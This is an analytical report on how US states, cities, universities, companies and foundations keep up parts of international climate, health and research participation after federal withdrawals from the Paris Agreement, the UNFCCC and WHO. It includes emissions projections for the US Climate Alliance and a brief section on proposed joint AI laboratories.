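# How states, universities, laboratories and companies keep up international participation after their government withdraws

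## What a withdrawal ends and what it leaves open

When a government leaves a treaty, an international organisation or a joint research project, other bodies in the same country sometimes continue part of its work. In November 2026 the US government sent no delegation to COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, but about 120 American officials and business leaders attended as observers, the Associated Press reported in *Democrats from all levels attend UN climate talks*. How much such bodies can preserve depends on what their government did as a member and whether it has actually left.

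Withdrawal means a national government's formal exit from a treaty, organisation or joint project. A government that stops paying or attending meetings without formally leaving is still a member, with a member's duties and most of its rights. A party to a treaty or a member of an organisation has full rights and duties, normally including a vote. An observer may attend meetings and can sometimes nominate experts, but has no vote.

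Subnational governments are states, provinces, regions, cities and counties. Non-state actors are universities, academies, companies, foundations and associations. Either becomes a substitute when it takes over part of what a national government did before it withdrew. National laboratories don't fit clearly into either group, because a national government owns them or pays most of their costs, though in the United States contractors run most of them for the Department of Energy.

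### Six functions of membership

A member government typically votes, pays, carries out commitments at home, supplies experts, receives information, and is legally bound to the other members. Not every international body requires all of these. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, sets no emission targets for anyone to carry out. It is still useful to separate these functions, because a substitute may be able to perform one very well and another not at all.

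Before leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), the United States paid it an average of $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million more in voluntary contributions, according to US government figures in Telegraph India's *US completes exit from WHO, leaving behind $130 million in unpaid dues*. A foundation could in principle replace some of the voluntary money, which was about five times the dues, but it could not take over the dues, since only a member owes them. The gap is also large for any private donor. WHO cut its upcoming base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, as Health Policy Watch reported in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The budget cut comes to roughly $1.1 billion.

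The loss of experts and information is harder to measure in money. Telegraph India reported that the United States also stopped its official participation in WHO's committees and technical working groups, apparently including the group that assesses which influenza strains are circulating. Their government no longer sends the American scientists who did this work, but a university could if WHO were willing to accept them from one. Information is harder to replace. Anyone can read what WHO publishes, but US officials acknowledged that they had not yet found a way to make up for the loss of other countries' data that might give early warning of a pandemic. Governments share some of that data with one another because they expect data in return, and a university or a company has much less to offer.

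The table below sets out what each kind of body could take over in principle, before any question of whether domestic law allows it.

| Function | State | University | National laboratory | Company | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | No | Only in bodies that admit non-governmental members | Only in bodies that admit research institutions | No, with rare exceptions | No, with rare exceptions |
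| Paying | Voluntary gifts | Small sums and staff time | Only with federal consent | Voluntary gifts, equipment | Voluntary gifts |
| Carrying out commitments | Yes, within its own powers | On its own campus | Through research, with federal consent | In its own operations | By paying others |
| Supplying experts | Its own officials | Yes, if the body accepts them | Yes, with federal consent | Yes, if the body accepts them | By paying salaries and travel |
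| Receiving information | Whatever observers receive | Whatever observers receive, plus research exchanges | Research exchanges, with federal consent | Whatever observers receive, plus commercial exchanges | Whatever observers receive |
| Being legally bound | Only by its own laws and agreements | Only by contract | Only by contract, with federal consent | Only by contract | Only by contract |

Substitutes are least able to replace a government's vote and its legal obligations. The main exception for voting is an organisation whose members are academies or agencies instead of governments, where a private academy can hold the country's seat and cast its vote. Legal obligation has no comparable exception. A US state can write the Paris targets into its own law, but a later legislature can repeal that law, and no foreign government would have a claim under the treaty if it did.

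States can contribute most by carrying out commitments, at least those that concern things they already regulate. Nearly half of US states, which account for about 60% of the American economy, have committed to emission cuts in line with the Paris Agreement, according to UA.News's *Over 120 US state and local leaders arrive at COP31 in Türkiye*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. A governor could not carry out a commitment to share military data, for example, or to admit inspectors to a federal site.

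### The US exits, 2017 to 2027

Most of the evidence on substitutes comes from the United States, which has left, or begun to leave, several bodies since 2017. The main dates are listed below.

- 1 June 2017: Trump announced that he intended to leave the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, as C2ES's *Paris Climate Agreement Q&A* (2021), a briefing from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, records.
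- 4 November 2019: Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave the United Nations formal notice. The agreement's own terms had ruled out any earlier notice, as *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* explains.
- 6 July 2020: the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO a year later.
- 4 November 2020: the first Paris withdrawal took effect.
- 20 January 2021: on President Joe Biden's first day, the United States deposited a new acceptance of the Paris Agreement. It also retracted the WHO notice, which had not yet taken effect, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2021).
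- 19 February 2021: the United States became a party to the Paris Agreement again, on the date given in UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement*.
- 22 January 2025: two days into Trump's second term, the United States again gave notice to WHO, which the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) on the WHO constitution records.
- 27 January 2025: the United States gave its second Paris notice, which the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) on the Paris Agreement records.
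- 7 January 2026: Trump signed the memorandum on 66 organisations.
- 22 January 2026: the US government declared its WHO withdrawal complete, in the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).
- 27 January 2026: the second Paris withdrawal took effect.
- 27 February 2026: the United States gave notice that it would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests.
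- 27 February 2027: the UNFCCC withdrawal takes effect.

The first Paris exit is the most studied of these, but its timing was unusual. It took effect 41 months after the announcement and lasted 107 days, so for nearly all of Trump's first term, the governors and mayors who promised to keep to the Paris targets worked alongside a federal government that was still a party. Whatever they achieved in those years is only weak evidence about substitutes for a government that has left an agreement, though it is evidence about substitutes for one that has lost interest.

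During COP31, the United States was outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). A party can leave the Convention one year after the UN receives its notice. The UN received the US notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. E&E News's *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*, which called the exit unprecedented, gave the same effective date. COP31 ran from 9 to 20 November 2026, according to Reuters's *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. The Associated Press wrote that the US government had pulled out of the entire process, which is a fair description of its conduct but legally premature. The United States still had a seat in the Convention's negotiations and chose to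 leave it empty. US observers could not fill that seat because it still belonged to their government. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, had already said in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the doors remained open for the United States to return.

The January memorandum also blurs the distinction between withdrawal and non-participation. It followed a review of US memberships and treaties that Trump had ordered on 4 February 2025. It covers 35 organisations outside the UN system, including the IPCC, and 31 UN entities, including the UNFCCC, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The full text, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal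 from a UN entity as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law", which is non-participation under the definitions above.

The looser wording makes sense because the list includes both treaties, such as the UNFCCC, and parts of the UN's own staff, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the Office of the Special Adviser on Africa. These offices have no member states, so a government can stop dealing with them but cannot withdraw from them. The UNFCCC does have an exit clause, so the memorandum was not enough, and the formal notice followed seven weeks later.

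Whether other institutions can take the government's place depends more on whom the memorandum addresses than on how it defines withdrawal. Trump directed "all executive departments and agencies" to act. He gave no instruction to states, private universities, companies or foundations, and nothing in the text forbids them to attend, pay or send experts. National laboratories are more likely to be affected, because the Department of Energy must comply and most of them depend on its funding.

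WHO is the hardest case because the two sides disagree about whether the United States has left. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. It has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*. Telegraph India put the debt at more than $130 million, Ahram Online at around $260 million and Health Policy Watch at some $280 million. The lowest figure is about half of Ahram Online's two-year total, so it may cover a single year. On any of these figures, the United States has not met the 1948 condition.

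The UN words its notice on the US withdrawal from WHO more cautiously than its notices on the Paris Agreement and the UNFCCC. In those two, it states that the US action "shall take effect" on a given day; in the WHO notice, it uses "would take effect". WHO describes the notification as pending before its governing bodies. In May 2026 a committee of its assembly agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid, a penalty that assumes the US is still a member. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, told Health Policy Watch that WHO regards the United States as a member until it pays.

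When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave WHO in 1949 and 1950, it refused to accept their withdrawal and listed them as inactive members. A few years later it let them resume active membership without a new accession, after they had paid a fraction of their arrears. The United States might one day benefit from the same treatment. In the meantime, the dispute over its status changes little for a hospital or a state health department, because the money, staff and official experts have already gone.

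### What a joint AI project would be

Under proposals for a joint AI project, several countries would pool money, computing power and staff to develop or study advanced artificial intelligence. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share facilities. "CERN for AI" has become a common slogan, but people use it to mean quite different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found many overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would do, and sorted them into five concepts.

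Proposals for international AI projects differ partly in who may join. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success, and linked the idea to €200 billion of AI investment. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo, for *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, that the scheme was normally aimed at EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, had no assured place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside two bodies modelled on nuclear inspection and nuclear non-proliferation. A US withdrawal would damage such a partnership far more than it would damage a European laboratory.

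Such a project would involve all six functions of membership, but their relative importance would differ. Members would contribute computing time as much as cash. Supplying experts would mean releasing engineers whom companies badly want to keep. The information shared would include unpublished methods and perhaps the trained models themselves, which members might be reluctant to give to a university in a country whose government had just withdrawn. Much would depend on whether the founding rules allowed non-governmental participants.

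A joint AI project already exists if one counts a laboratory that is still being planned. On 2 December 2026 France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is to be a non-profit laboratory, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The French presidency put the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of support over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The American chip maker AMD is a founding partner, although the United States is not among the seven states. The governments are considering 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, about what 11,400 processors would deliver running around the clock.

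EFAI comes closer to the definition than the partnership that CERN itself announced with the French company Mistral in October 2026. According to Reuters's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, that partnership is a statement of intent between a laboratory and a company to build a model for collider physics, with no published budget or timetable. But EFAI was still mostly a plan at its launch. The states were preparing the public consortium that is to own the laboratory, each country had yet to complete its national procedures for joining, and the founders had not agreed on how many computing hours each would contribute.

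## Pursuing the Paris goals without Washington: the US Climate Alliance and America Is All In

US states have tried longer in climate policy than in any other field to carry out commitments that Washington gave up, and two coalitions organise most of the effort. The US Climate Alliance consists of governors, while America Is All In also includes mayors, companies, universities and others. Members of both make their promises to one another and to the public.

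### Who belongs and what they promise

The governors of Washington, New York and California launched the US Climate Alliance on 1 June 2017, the day Trump announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement. They meant to help fill the gap he left, according to the Alliance's 2025 annual report, *Pressing Forward*. Two dozen governors now belong, and their states and territories hold nearly 55% of the US population. The Alliance calls itself bipartisan, but the encyclopedia article *United States Climate Alliance* lists only one Republican among the current governors, Vermont's, although Massachusetts and Maryland joined under Republicans. Kansas, Kentucky and Virginia have Democratic governors but are not members.

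Alliance membership belongs to the governor as much as to the state. New Jersey had been a member since 2018, but its new governor, Mikie Sherrill, announced in March 2026 that she had joined. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) presented this as confirmation that the state was staying in. Governors can presumably also leave by announcement.

Members make four commitments. The main one is to cut their collective net greenhouse gas emissions (what they emit minus what their forests and soils absorb) from 2005 levels by at least 26–28% by 2025, 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035, and to reach net zero by 2050. They also promise to speed up climate policies, centre those policies on equity and good jobs, and report their progress to the rest of the world. The 2035 range matches the Biden administration's target for the whole country.

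The US Climate Alliance's emission target is collective. It assigns no share of the cut to any one state, so no governor can break the commitment alone, and it sets no penalty if the whole group misses. A state that falls behind is accountable to its own voters, and is legally bound if it has written a target into its own law.

America Is All In formed in 2021 from two efforts that began in 2017. One was We Are Still In, a declaration of support for the Paris Agreement signed by mayors, governors, companies and universities. The other was America's Pledge, which former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, started in order to count what such groups were achieving. The DDP Initiative, a network of researchers on national climate policy, instead describes America Is All In as a new name for We Are Still In. In November 2026, Reuters described the coalition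 as made up mostly of Democratic governors, mayors, local officials and members of Congress.

Signatories of We Are Still In declared their support, but the declaration gave them no individual emission targets. America Is All In measures itself against the national goal of a 50–52% cut in emissions by 2030. Its blueprint for halving emissions by that year, published while Biden was president, relied on cities, states and businesses, but also on major federal investment.

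America Is All In appears to have a wider reach than the Alliance. *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that non-federal actors taking climate action represent about two-thirds of the US population and three-quarters of GDP, which would make them the world's third largest economy. These figures include places such as Austin, which aims for net zero by 2040 though Texas is outside the Alliance. A mayor has authority over things like zoning, waste and local transport, but usually not over nearby power stations and refineries.

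Shares of GDP also overstate how much of the country's emissions both coalitions cover. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) put its members at 59% of GDP but only 43% of net greenhouse gas emissions. The rest of the country therefore emitted nearly twice as much per dollar of output, and most of the remaining emissions are in states whose governors have not made the alliance's commitments.

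### How analysts turn pledges into a national figure

America Is All In has an analytical team that converts thousands of separate policies into tonnes of emissions to estimate their combined effect. America Is All In (2022) said the team included the energy research group RMI and the Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland. Nate Hultman, the centre's director, and colleagues published a paper on the problem in *Nature Communications* in 2020. An early report led by Hultman, covered by the university's news site Maryland Today, had the same structure as later ones. It estimated where existing action by states, cities and businesses was heading and what they could achieve by 2030 if they did more, then proposed a strategy in which the federal government returned.

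Analysts begin with an inventory of policies. *New Database Highlights City Climate Policies*, which the Center for Global Sustainability released with America Is All In in September 2026, describes the most recent addition, a database of more than 1,400 climate and energy policies from 157 large cities in 48 states. The Alliance counts more than 2,300 actions by its members since 2017, but some are laws that close coal plants and others are plans or task forces, so a long inventory does not imply a large cut in emissions. Analysts can use only the policies that they can convert into a quantity, such as the share of clean electricity by a given year.

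Pledges by states, cities and companies can overlap, so adding them together can count the same cuts more than once. In a hypothetical example, a state's power stations emit 100 million tonnes a year and the state requires a 40% cut. A city responsible for a quarter of those emissions promises to cut its share by 60%, or 15 million tonnes. Adding the two pledges gives 55 million tonnes. But the state rule already covers 10 million of the city's 15 million, so the city adds at most 5 million and the true total is at most 45 million. If the state rule sets a statewide average, a utility that cuts more in the city can cut less elsewhere and still comply, leaving the total at 40 million. A company in the same city that pledges to buy clean power is promising some of the same tonnes a third time.

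Zhao and colleagues then put the remaining policies into an integrated assessment model, a simulation that links energy, the economy and land use. They sorted the 50 states and the District of Columbia into three tiers, separately for electricity, transport, buildings, industry and land, based mostly on the policies each state already had. In the model, top-tier states adopt the most ambitious policies, middle-tier states adopt them more slowly, and bottom-tier states adopt few. A model is necessary because policies affect one another. Electric cars and heat pumps cut emissions from petrol and gas but raise demand for electricity, so their overall effect on emissions depends on how that electricity is generated. In the most ambitious scenario, electricity demand grows by 34% between 2021 and 2035, against 24% under existing policies.

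Finally, "baseline" can mean either the base year or the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policies. The base year matters because, on the Alliance's figures, US net emissions in 2023 were 19% below 2005 levels but only 4% below 1990 levels, so choosing 2005 makes US progress look almost five times as large. A cut "from 2005 levels" also doesn't show how much the policies reduced emissions relative to the counterfactual, though people often read it that way.

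The final sum is a weighted average. If members produced a share *s* of emissions in the base year and cut them by *a*, while the rest of the country cuts by *b*, then

national cut = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If members account for 42% of US emissions and cut theirs by 50%, while everyone else cuts by 20%, total emissions fall by 32.6%. Members contribute 21 percentage points of that reduction and the rest contribute 11.6. The 50% and 20% cuts are purely illustrative.

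The formula requires the members' share of emissions in 2005, but the 42% used here is for a later year. The encyclopedia article gives it as their share of carbon dioxide emissions in 2020, while the Alliance's own figure of 43% covers all greenhouse gases. The 2005 share must have been higher, since members have cut emissions faster than the other states. National emissions in 2023 were 81% of their 2005 level, and members' emissions were 76% of theirs, so a recent share of 42 or 43% implies a 2005 share of 45 or 46%. Using 45% with the same illustrative cuts gives 33.5%, which changes the result by about one percentage point.

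By a rough estimate, the Alliance could not meet the national target Biden set by itself. Its members had cut emissions by 24% by 2023 and the country as a whole by 19%, which means the rest of the country had cut by about 15%. If members met the lower end of their 2035 pledge, 61%, and everyone else stayed at 15%, the national cut would be about 36%, or 25 points short of the target.

### The 46% estimate and its assumptions

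During COP31, the coalition's headline figure was a potential 46% cut in US carbon emissions between 2005 and 2035. According to UA.News' *More than 120 US state and local leaders arrive at climate summit*, America Is All In and the Maryland centre estimated that current state policies, market trends and falling technology costs could achieve this cut. The estimate comes from the Center for Global Sustainability's *America's Better Pathway*, which Zhao and colleagues published on 12 November 2026, three days into the conference. It compares a Current Pathway, which continues existing policies and trends, including federal rollbacks, with a Better Pathway, which adds further state and city policies and stronger market drivers.

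The news report's wording would put the 46% in the Current Pathway, but I doubt it belongs there.

A year earlier, the same centre estimated that existing policies would cut emissions by 35%, and no change in federal policy since then explains the eleven-point increase. The 46% is also hard to reconcile with the Alliance's own modelling, in which existing policies cut members' emissions by 39% by 2035. For the country to reach 46%, states outside the Alliance would have to cut theirs by about 52%, far more than the states that have promised cuts. The 46% is more likely an estimate of what the country could achieve if states and cities adopted new policies.

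The assumptions behind each figure are more explicit in the 2025 report. For the 35% cut, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the federal tax credits for clean energy end early, as Congress decided in 2025, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeals its limits on emissions from power stations and vehicles, and that California loses the waiver that lets it set its own vehicle standards. They also assumed that states continue their existing policies. The cut rises to 44% if the leading states do more and the others follow more slowly with weaker policies. It reaches 56% only if all states adopt ambitious policies and the federal government returns to climate policy after 2028.

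Without Washington, states can deepen the emissions cut in 2035 from 35% to 44%, a difference of about 620 million tonnes. This involves less new construction in the power sector than one might expect. Solar, wind and battery capacity grows by 57 gigawatts a year in 2035 if the leading states do more, compared with 52 if nobody does and 117 if all states and the federal government do. Part of the explanation, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that the leading states have already adopted many of the strongest policies open to them, and the other states account for nearly 80% of the growth in electricity demand.

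Earlier and outside projections differ widely, mostly because they assume different federal policies. In 2024, before the rollbacks, the Maryland centre thought a 65% cut in emissions was possible by 2035 if every level of government did far more and federal incentives ran for another five years, as Maryland Today reported. The research firm Rhodium Group now expects a cut of 27–41% by 2040, according to Semafor's *US emissions reductions fall short of Biden-era goals*.

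| Projection | Federal policy assumed | Cut from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland centre, 2024 | Incentives extended, stronger rules | 65% by 2035 |
| Zhao and colleagues, existing policies | Rollbacks stay | 35% by 2035 |
| Zhao and colleagues, leading states do more | Rollbacks stay | 44% by 2035 |
| Zhao and colleagues, all states do more | Renewed engagement after 2028 | 56% by 2035 |
| Maryland centre, 2026 | Rollbacks probably stay | 46% by 2035 |
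| Rhodium Group, 2026 | Reflects Trump-era changes | 27–41% by 2040 |

Even with five more years to run, Rhodium's most optimistic case is still below 46%. This matters because Rhodium is not a critic of the coalitions, and the Alliance uses its data to measure its own emissions. The Maryland centre has closer ties to the coalitions. It is part of America Is All In's analytical team, and Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for the 2025 report. Those ties are no reason to dismiss its figures, but the scenarios with the most attractive headline figures also assume the most new policy.

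Even the centre's own figures can be hard to reconcile. A separate Center for Global Sustainability web page gives a range of 54–56% by 2035 for "non-federal leadership", and the lower end assumes that only the climate-leading states adopt ambitious policies. The 2025 report's figure for a similar-sounding case is ten points lower. The web page may assume a federal return after 2028 at both ends of the range, in which case the label "non-federal" would not be quite accurate.

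### Measured emissions and who deserves the credit

Alliance members cut their net emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023 while their economies grew by 34%. Their emissions from electricity fell by 45% and those from transport by 17%, while transport emissions in the rest of the country stayed flat. These reductions are larger than the national average, but the figures alone don't show whether the Alliance caused them.

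Twelve of those eighteen years came before the Alliance existed, as did several of the policies it credits. Seven northeastern states set up the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market, in 2005 and began auctioning allowances in 2008. California has led the country on vehicle emissions for almost 60 years, according to TriplePundit's *When U.S. States Speak on Climate Action, Companies Listen*. States with records like these were the most likely to join a climate coalition, so differences between members and non-members partly reflect which states chose to join.

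If members had cut emissions by only 15%, like the rest of the country, the national cut in 2023 would have been 15% instead of 19%. The differences between members and other states, including their policies, industries and head start, therefore account for about four percentage points of the national cut. The effect of state policy could be larger, because Zhao and colleagues found that renewable energy standards in leading states also encourage construction in neighbouring ones. If some of the members' factories and power generation moved to other states, the effect could be smaller.

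Market prices explain much of the rest. Zhao and colleagues attribute the national decline mainly to lower coal use and better energy efficiency. By the Alliance's own count, US renewable generation grew by 740 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2024, and state policies required only 300 of those, or about 41%. Zhao and colleagues put the contribution of state renewable standards at close to half. Both figures may overstate the effect of the rules, since some of the required wind and solar farms would have been worth building anyway.

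Several causes combined to lower emissions in Illinois. The state cut net emissions by 32% between 2005 and 2023, more than the Alliance average, mainly because its power stations shifted to natural gas and renewables, according to CBS News' *Illinois EPA releases 'Comprehensive Climate Action Plan' to reach 'net zero' emissions*. Switching from coal to gas lowers emissions with or without a state climate commitment. Transport emissions also fell, thanks to fuel-efficiency standards and the gradual spread of electric cars.

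The Alliance members' emissions cuts still depend partly on federal policy. The consultancy E3, which models the members' emissions for the Alliance, projected that they would fall to 48% below 2005 levels by 2035 under the policies in place in January 2025. With the federal rollbacks, E3 expects a 39% cut, nine points less. If all members adopted the policies that at least one of them already has or is considering, E3 estimates that their 2035 emissions would be 20% lower than with the rollbacks alone, which works out to about 51% below 2005 levels. That would more than make up for the lost federal policies but still miss the 61–66% pledge by at least ten points.

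None of these scenarios isolates the coalitions' effect. To do that, a modeller would have to start with every state's policies, remove only the Alliance, and estimate which policies the states would have dropped or never passed. Neither E3 nor the Maryland centre has published such a run, so the case for the Alliance has to rest on specific things states have done together. In 2025 it took over two programmes that its members had run in partnership with the federal government, one on buying low-carbon materials and one on modernising the electricity grid. After Congress moved against state vehicle rules, 11 of its governors launched the Affordable Clean Cars Coalition, which has since grown to 13 states. Both are examples of substitution in the strict sense, but neither has produced an emissions figure so far.

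The members' promise to report their progress also depends on Washington. To calculate the 24%, the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) used EPA data for 2023 that became public only through a freedom of information request. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, published the data in May 2025. If the EPA stops collecting such data, there will be nothing to request, and the states will have to build their own inventory or rely on private estimates.

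Past errors give some reason for caution about all the projections. In 2005 the US Energy Information Administration expected energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 21% by 2021. Actual emissions in 2021 were nearly 36% below the forecast, a larger error than the gap between the best and worst of the Maryland centre's 2025 scenarios. That forecast was too pessimistic, and cheap gas, solar and wind could again keep emissions below projections. But more recent revisions have raised projected emissions.

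The Alliance's first deadline, for a 26% cut in emissions by 2025, has passed. In 2023 the cut stood at 24%, and the Alliance said the target was within its margin of error. But a mild late winter and early spring had helped lower household emissions by 7% that year. In 2025 a cold winter and new data centres pushed energy use up. Harlan (2026) reported in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that the UN's *Emissions Gap Report* identified the United States as the major exception to a slowdown in emissions among the G20 economies that year. This national result does not show that Alliance members missed their target, but it makes a comfortable success less likely.

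### States and companies that have fallen back

Maryland has one of the stricter state targets, a legal requirement to cut emissions by 60% from 2006 levels by 2031. In 2023 researchers at the Maryland centre found that the state was on course to cut emissions by half. Their newer estimate is 42%, according to The Banner's *Maryland's plan to slash emissions is behind schedule*. The expected cut in transport emissions shrank from 38% to 23%, partly because federal support for electric cars ended. Maryland and California have delayed their own rules on electric vehicle sales.

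Pennsylvania, which had joined RGGI in 2022, went further and left it altogether in November 2025, during budget negotiations between Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, and a divided legislature. The Alliance's annual report, published the same month, features Shapiro's energy plan among its members' achievements. This doesn't contradict the Alliance's commitments, which don't require a member to keep any particular policy. New Jersey had also left RGGI, under a Republican governor in 2012, before the Alliance existed, and it returned under a Democrat in 2020.

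Illinois has kept its main climate law, which requires an end to carbon-emitting power generation by 2050. But its environmental agency expects existing policies to cut emissions by only 53% by then, whereas the Alliance has promised net zero by the same year.

Companies can step back even more easily, since most of their pledges are voluntary. TriplePundit, drawing on the work of Lily Hsueh of Arizona State University, contrasts Wells Fargo, which scaled back its climate commitments, with Walmart, which has continued. Two companies are too few to show how common retreat is. Hsueh argues that pressure from states, the European Union and customers still gives large firms reasons to cut emissions, and California's laws matter to any company that sells there.

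A broken corporate pledge would weaken the projections, but it would not show up directly in the Alliance's 24%, which measures all emissions within its members' borders. The 56% scenario from Zhao and colleagues relies on strong business commitments, including from car makers, to help increase action in states that have so far done little. If those commitments are unreliable, the scenario requires even more federal action.

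The coalitions answer that Washington is to blame for much of the slowdown and that states still have enough power to make progress. When America Is All In presented the 2025 projections, it stressed what states and cities can do about electricity, transport and methane. The Alliance calls the shift to clean energy "likely irreversible", and in *Alliance Governors Spotlight Action to Slash Climate Pollution, Energy Costs* (2026) it also blames federal actions for rising household energy bills. Alden Meyer of the think tank E3G, who has followed the UN talks since 1991, partly supports the coalitions' view. He said in Exame's *COP31* (2026) that Trump had slowed investment in renewable power without reversing it, and that clean sources received more than 90% of new US investment in electricity generation the previous year, but he did not think states and cities could fill the gap.

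Maryland offers the clearest evidence of how much of a state's shortfall is due to federal policy, because the researchers also ran their model without the rollbacks. In that run, the state cuts emissions 45% by 2031 instead of 42%. The model included only explicit federal policies, not the administration's general hostility to offshore wind, so three points may understate the federal effect. But Maryland is projected to miss its legal target by 18 points, and the researchers also point to data centres that use more power than they had expected, a coal plant that is staying open longer to supply them, and solar and wind farms that the state has been slow to build.

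## Attending and funding climate talks without a seat

US states and cities can cut their own emissions without any foreign government's consent. Taking part in international climate talks is harder, because only parties to the treaty negotiate and owe dues. Since 2017, American governors, mayors and lawmakers have still attended the conferences, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation has paid the UN climate secretariat, which runs them.

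### How a governor gets in

A governor or mayor can enter a UN climate conference as part of a national delegation or through an observer organisation. The European Committee of the Regions (2026), an EU assembly of local and regional politicians, named nine members, including the president of Andalusia, to attend COP31 in Antalya as part of the EU's delegation. American governors and mayors could not attend this way because the US government sent no delegation.

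Article 7 of the UNFCCC lets any qualified body, governmental or not, attend as an observer if it asks to, unless a third of the parties present object. The US government therefore could not have kept American observers out by itself. An admitted body names its own delegates, so a governor can attend as a delegate of a coalition or a network of cities. The secretariat also recognises groups of observers, called constituencies, including one for Local Governments and Municipal Authorities that represents subnational governments worldwide.

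Even local governments whose country is a party have little formal standing. The Committee of the Regions is campaigning for an official dialogue whose results would feed into the negotiations. Holm and Fernandez, in *Global Climate Leadership in an Era of National Retreat*, ask for more speaking slots and a role in technical working groups. They work for The Climate Registry, which helps organisations report their emissions and has organised US subnational delegations for years.

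Observers do most of their work outside the formal sessions. They can host events in a pavilion, an exhibition space at the conference, and meet anyone who agrees to see them. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, Governor Gavin Newsom of California met foreign ministers and signed a declaration on closer cooperation with the German state of Baden-Württemberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Rebukes Absent Trump at UN Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025).

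Todd Stern, the US climate envoy when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and Trigg Talley, his former State Department colleague, also came to advise the delegation's state and local leaders, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance's *Governors Evers and Lujan Grisham, Mayor Gallego, and Gina McCarthy to Lead* (2025). They knew how the talks worked, but they no longer had instructions from a government or any power to make concessions.

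Final agreements at these talks need near-unanimous approval, so a party's main power is its ability to object. Observers can't object, which limits them more than having no vote. They can suggest wording to a friendly delegate, but a party has to propose it. A governor also can't bind the country, so Newsom can make promises only about California.

Some American rhetoric obscures the fact that the federal government was the only part of the United States ever legally in the Paris Agreement. Jay Inslee, a former governor of Washington state, said in DW's *Trump is not going to COP30 in Brazil, but America is* (2025) that only one part of the country, the federal government, had pulled out. That is a fair enough description of American opinion, but it could suggest that other parts of the country are still legally in the agreement.

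### Bonn, Belém and Antalya

At COP23 in Bonn in November 2017, the governors and mayors worked alongside an official US delegation. Trump had already announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, but US diplomats still negotiated. The federal government did not provide the usual American pavilion, so Bloomberg paid for most of a replacement, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg provides funding for UN Climate Change Secretariat*.

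He and Jerry Brown also submitted the first America's Pledge report to the UN in place of the federal "nationally determined contribution", the climate plan that each party files under the Paris Agreement. The submission had no legal effect, since only parties can file such plans under the agreement. The report was also an analysis of US emissions, whereas a national plan sets out what a country intends to do about them.

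COP30 in November 2025 was the first of these conferences without official US representation since they began in 1995, according to ABC News' *The Trump administration didn't send a delegation to COP30*. The only other countries absent were Afghanistan, Myanmar and San Marino. The United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement and could have negotiated in Belém on the same terms as in Bonn.

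The Americans who did go to Brazil called themselves a delegation of more than 100 local leaders. That figure covers three events in two cities: a forum and a mayors' summit in Rio de Janeiro, and COP30 itself in Belém. The Alliance said that more than 35 mayors, 50 city officials and over a dozen senior state officials would take part in the forum or COP30. Three of the four events on the organisers' published programme took place in Rio, the week before COP30 opened. ABC News and DW both reported that about 100 people attended the climate talks, but the number who went on to Belém may have been lower.

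The federal government can make trips to climate talks harder without forbidding them. Before COP30, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained that the government had arranged no embassy support for Americans attending, according to TAG24's *100 local US leaders to attend COP30 climate talks*. A government shutdown then kept most members of Congress at home, though Whitehouse went.

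At COP31 the non-federal delegation was only slightly larger, at about 120, but it included 18 Democratic members of Congress. Hürriyet Daily News' *US lawmakers to attend climate summit in southern Türkiye* reported that 19 were expected, in a group led by a think tank, the Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition Institute. Like the mayors, the members of Congress had no right to negotiate, but they vote on federal spending and law, and their party had just won both houses in the midterm elections.

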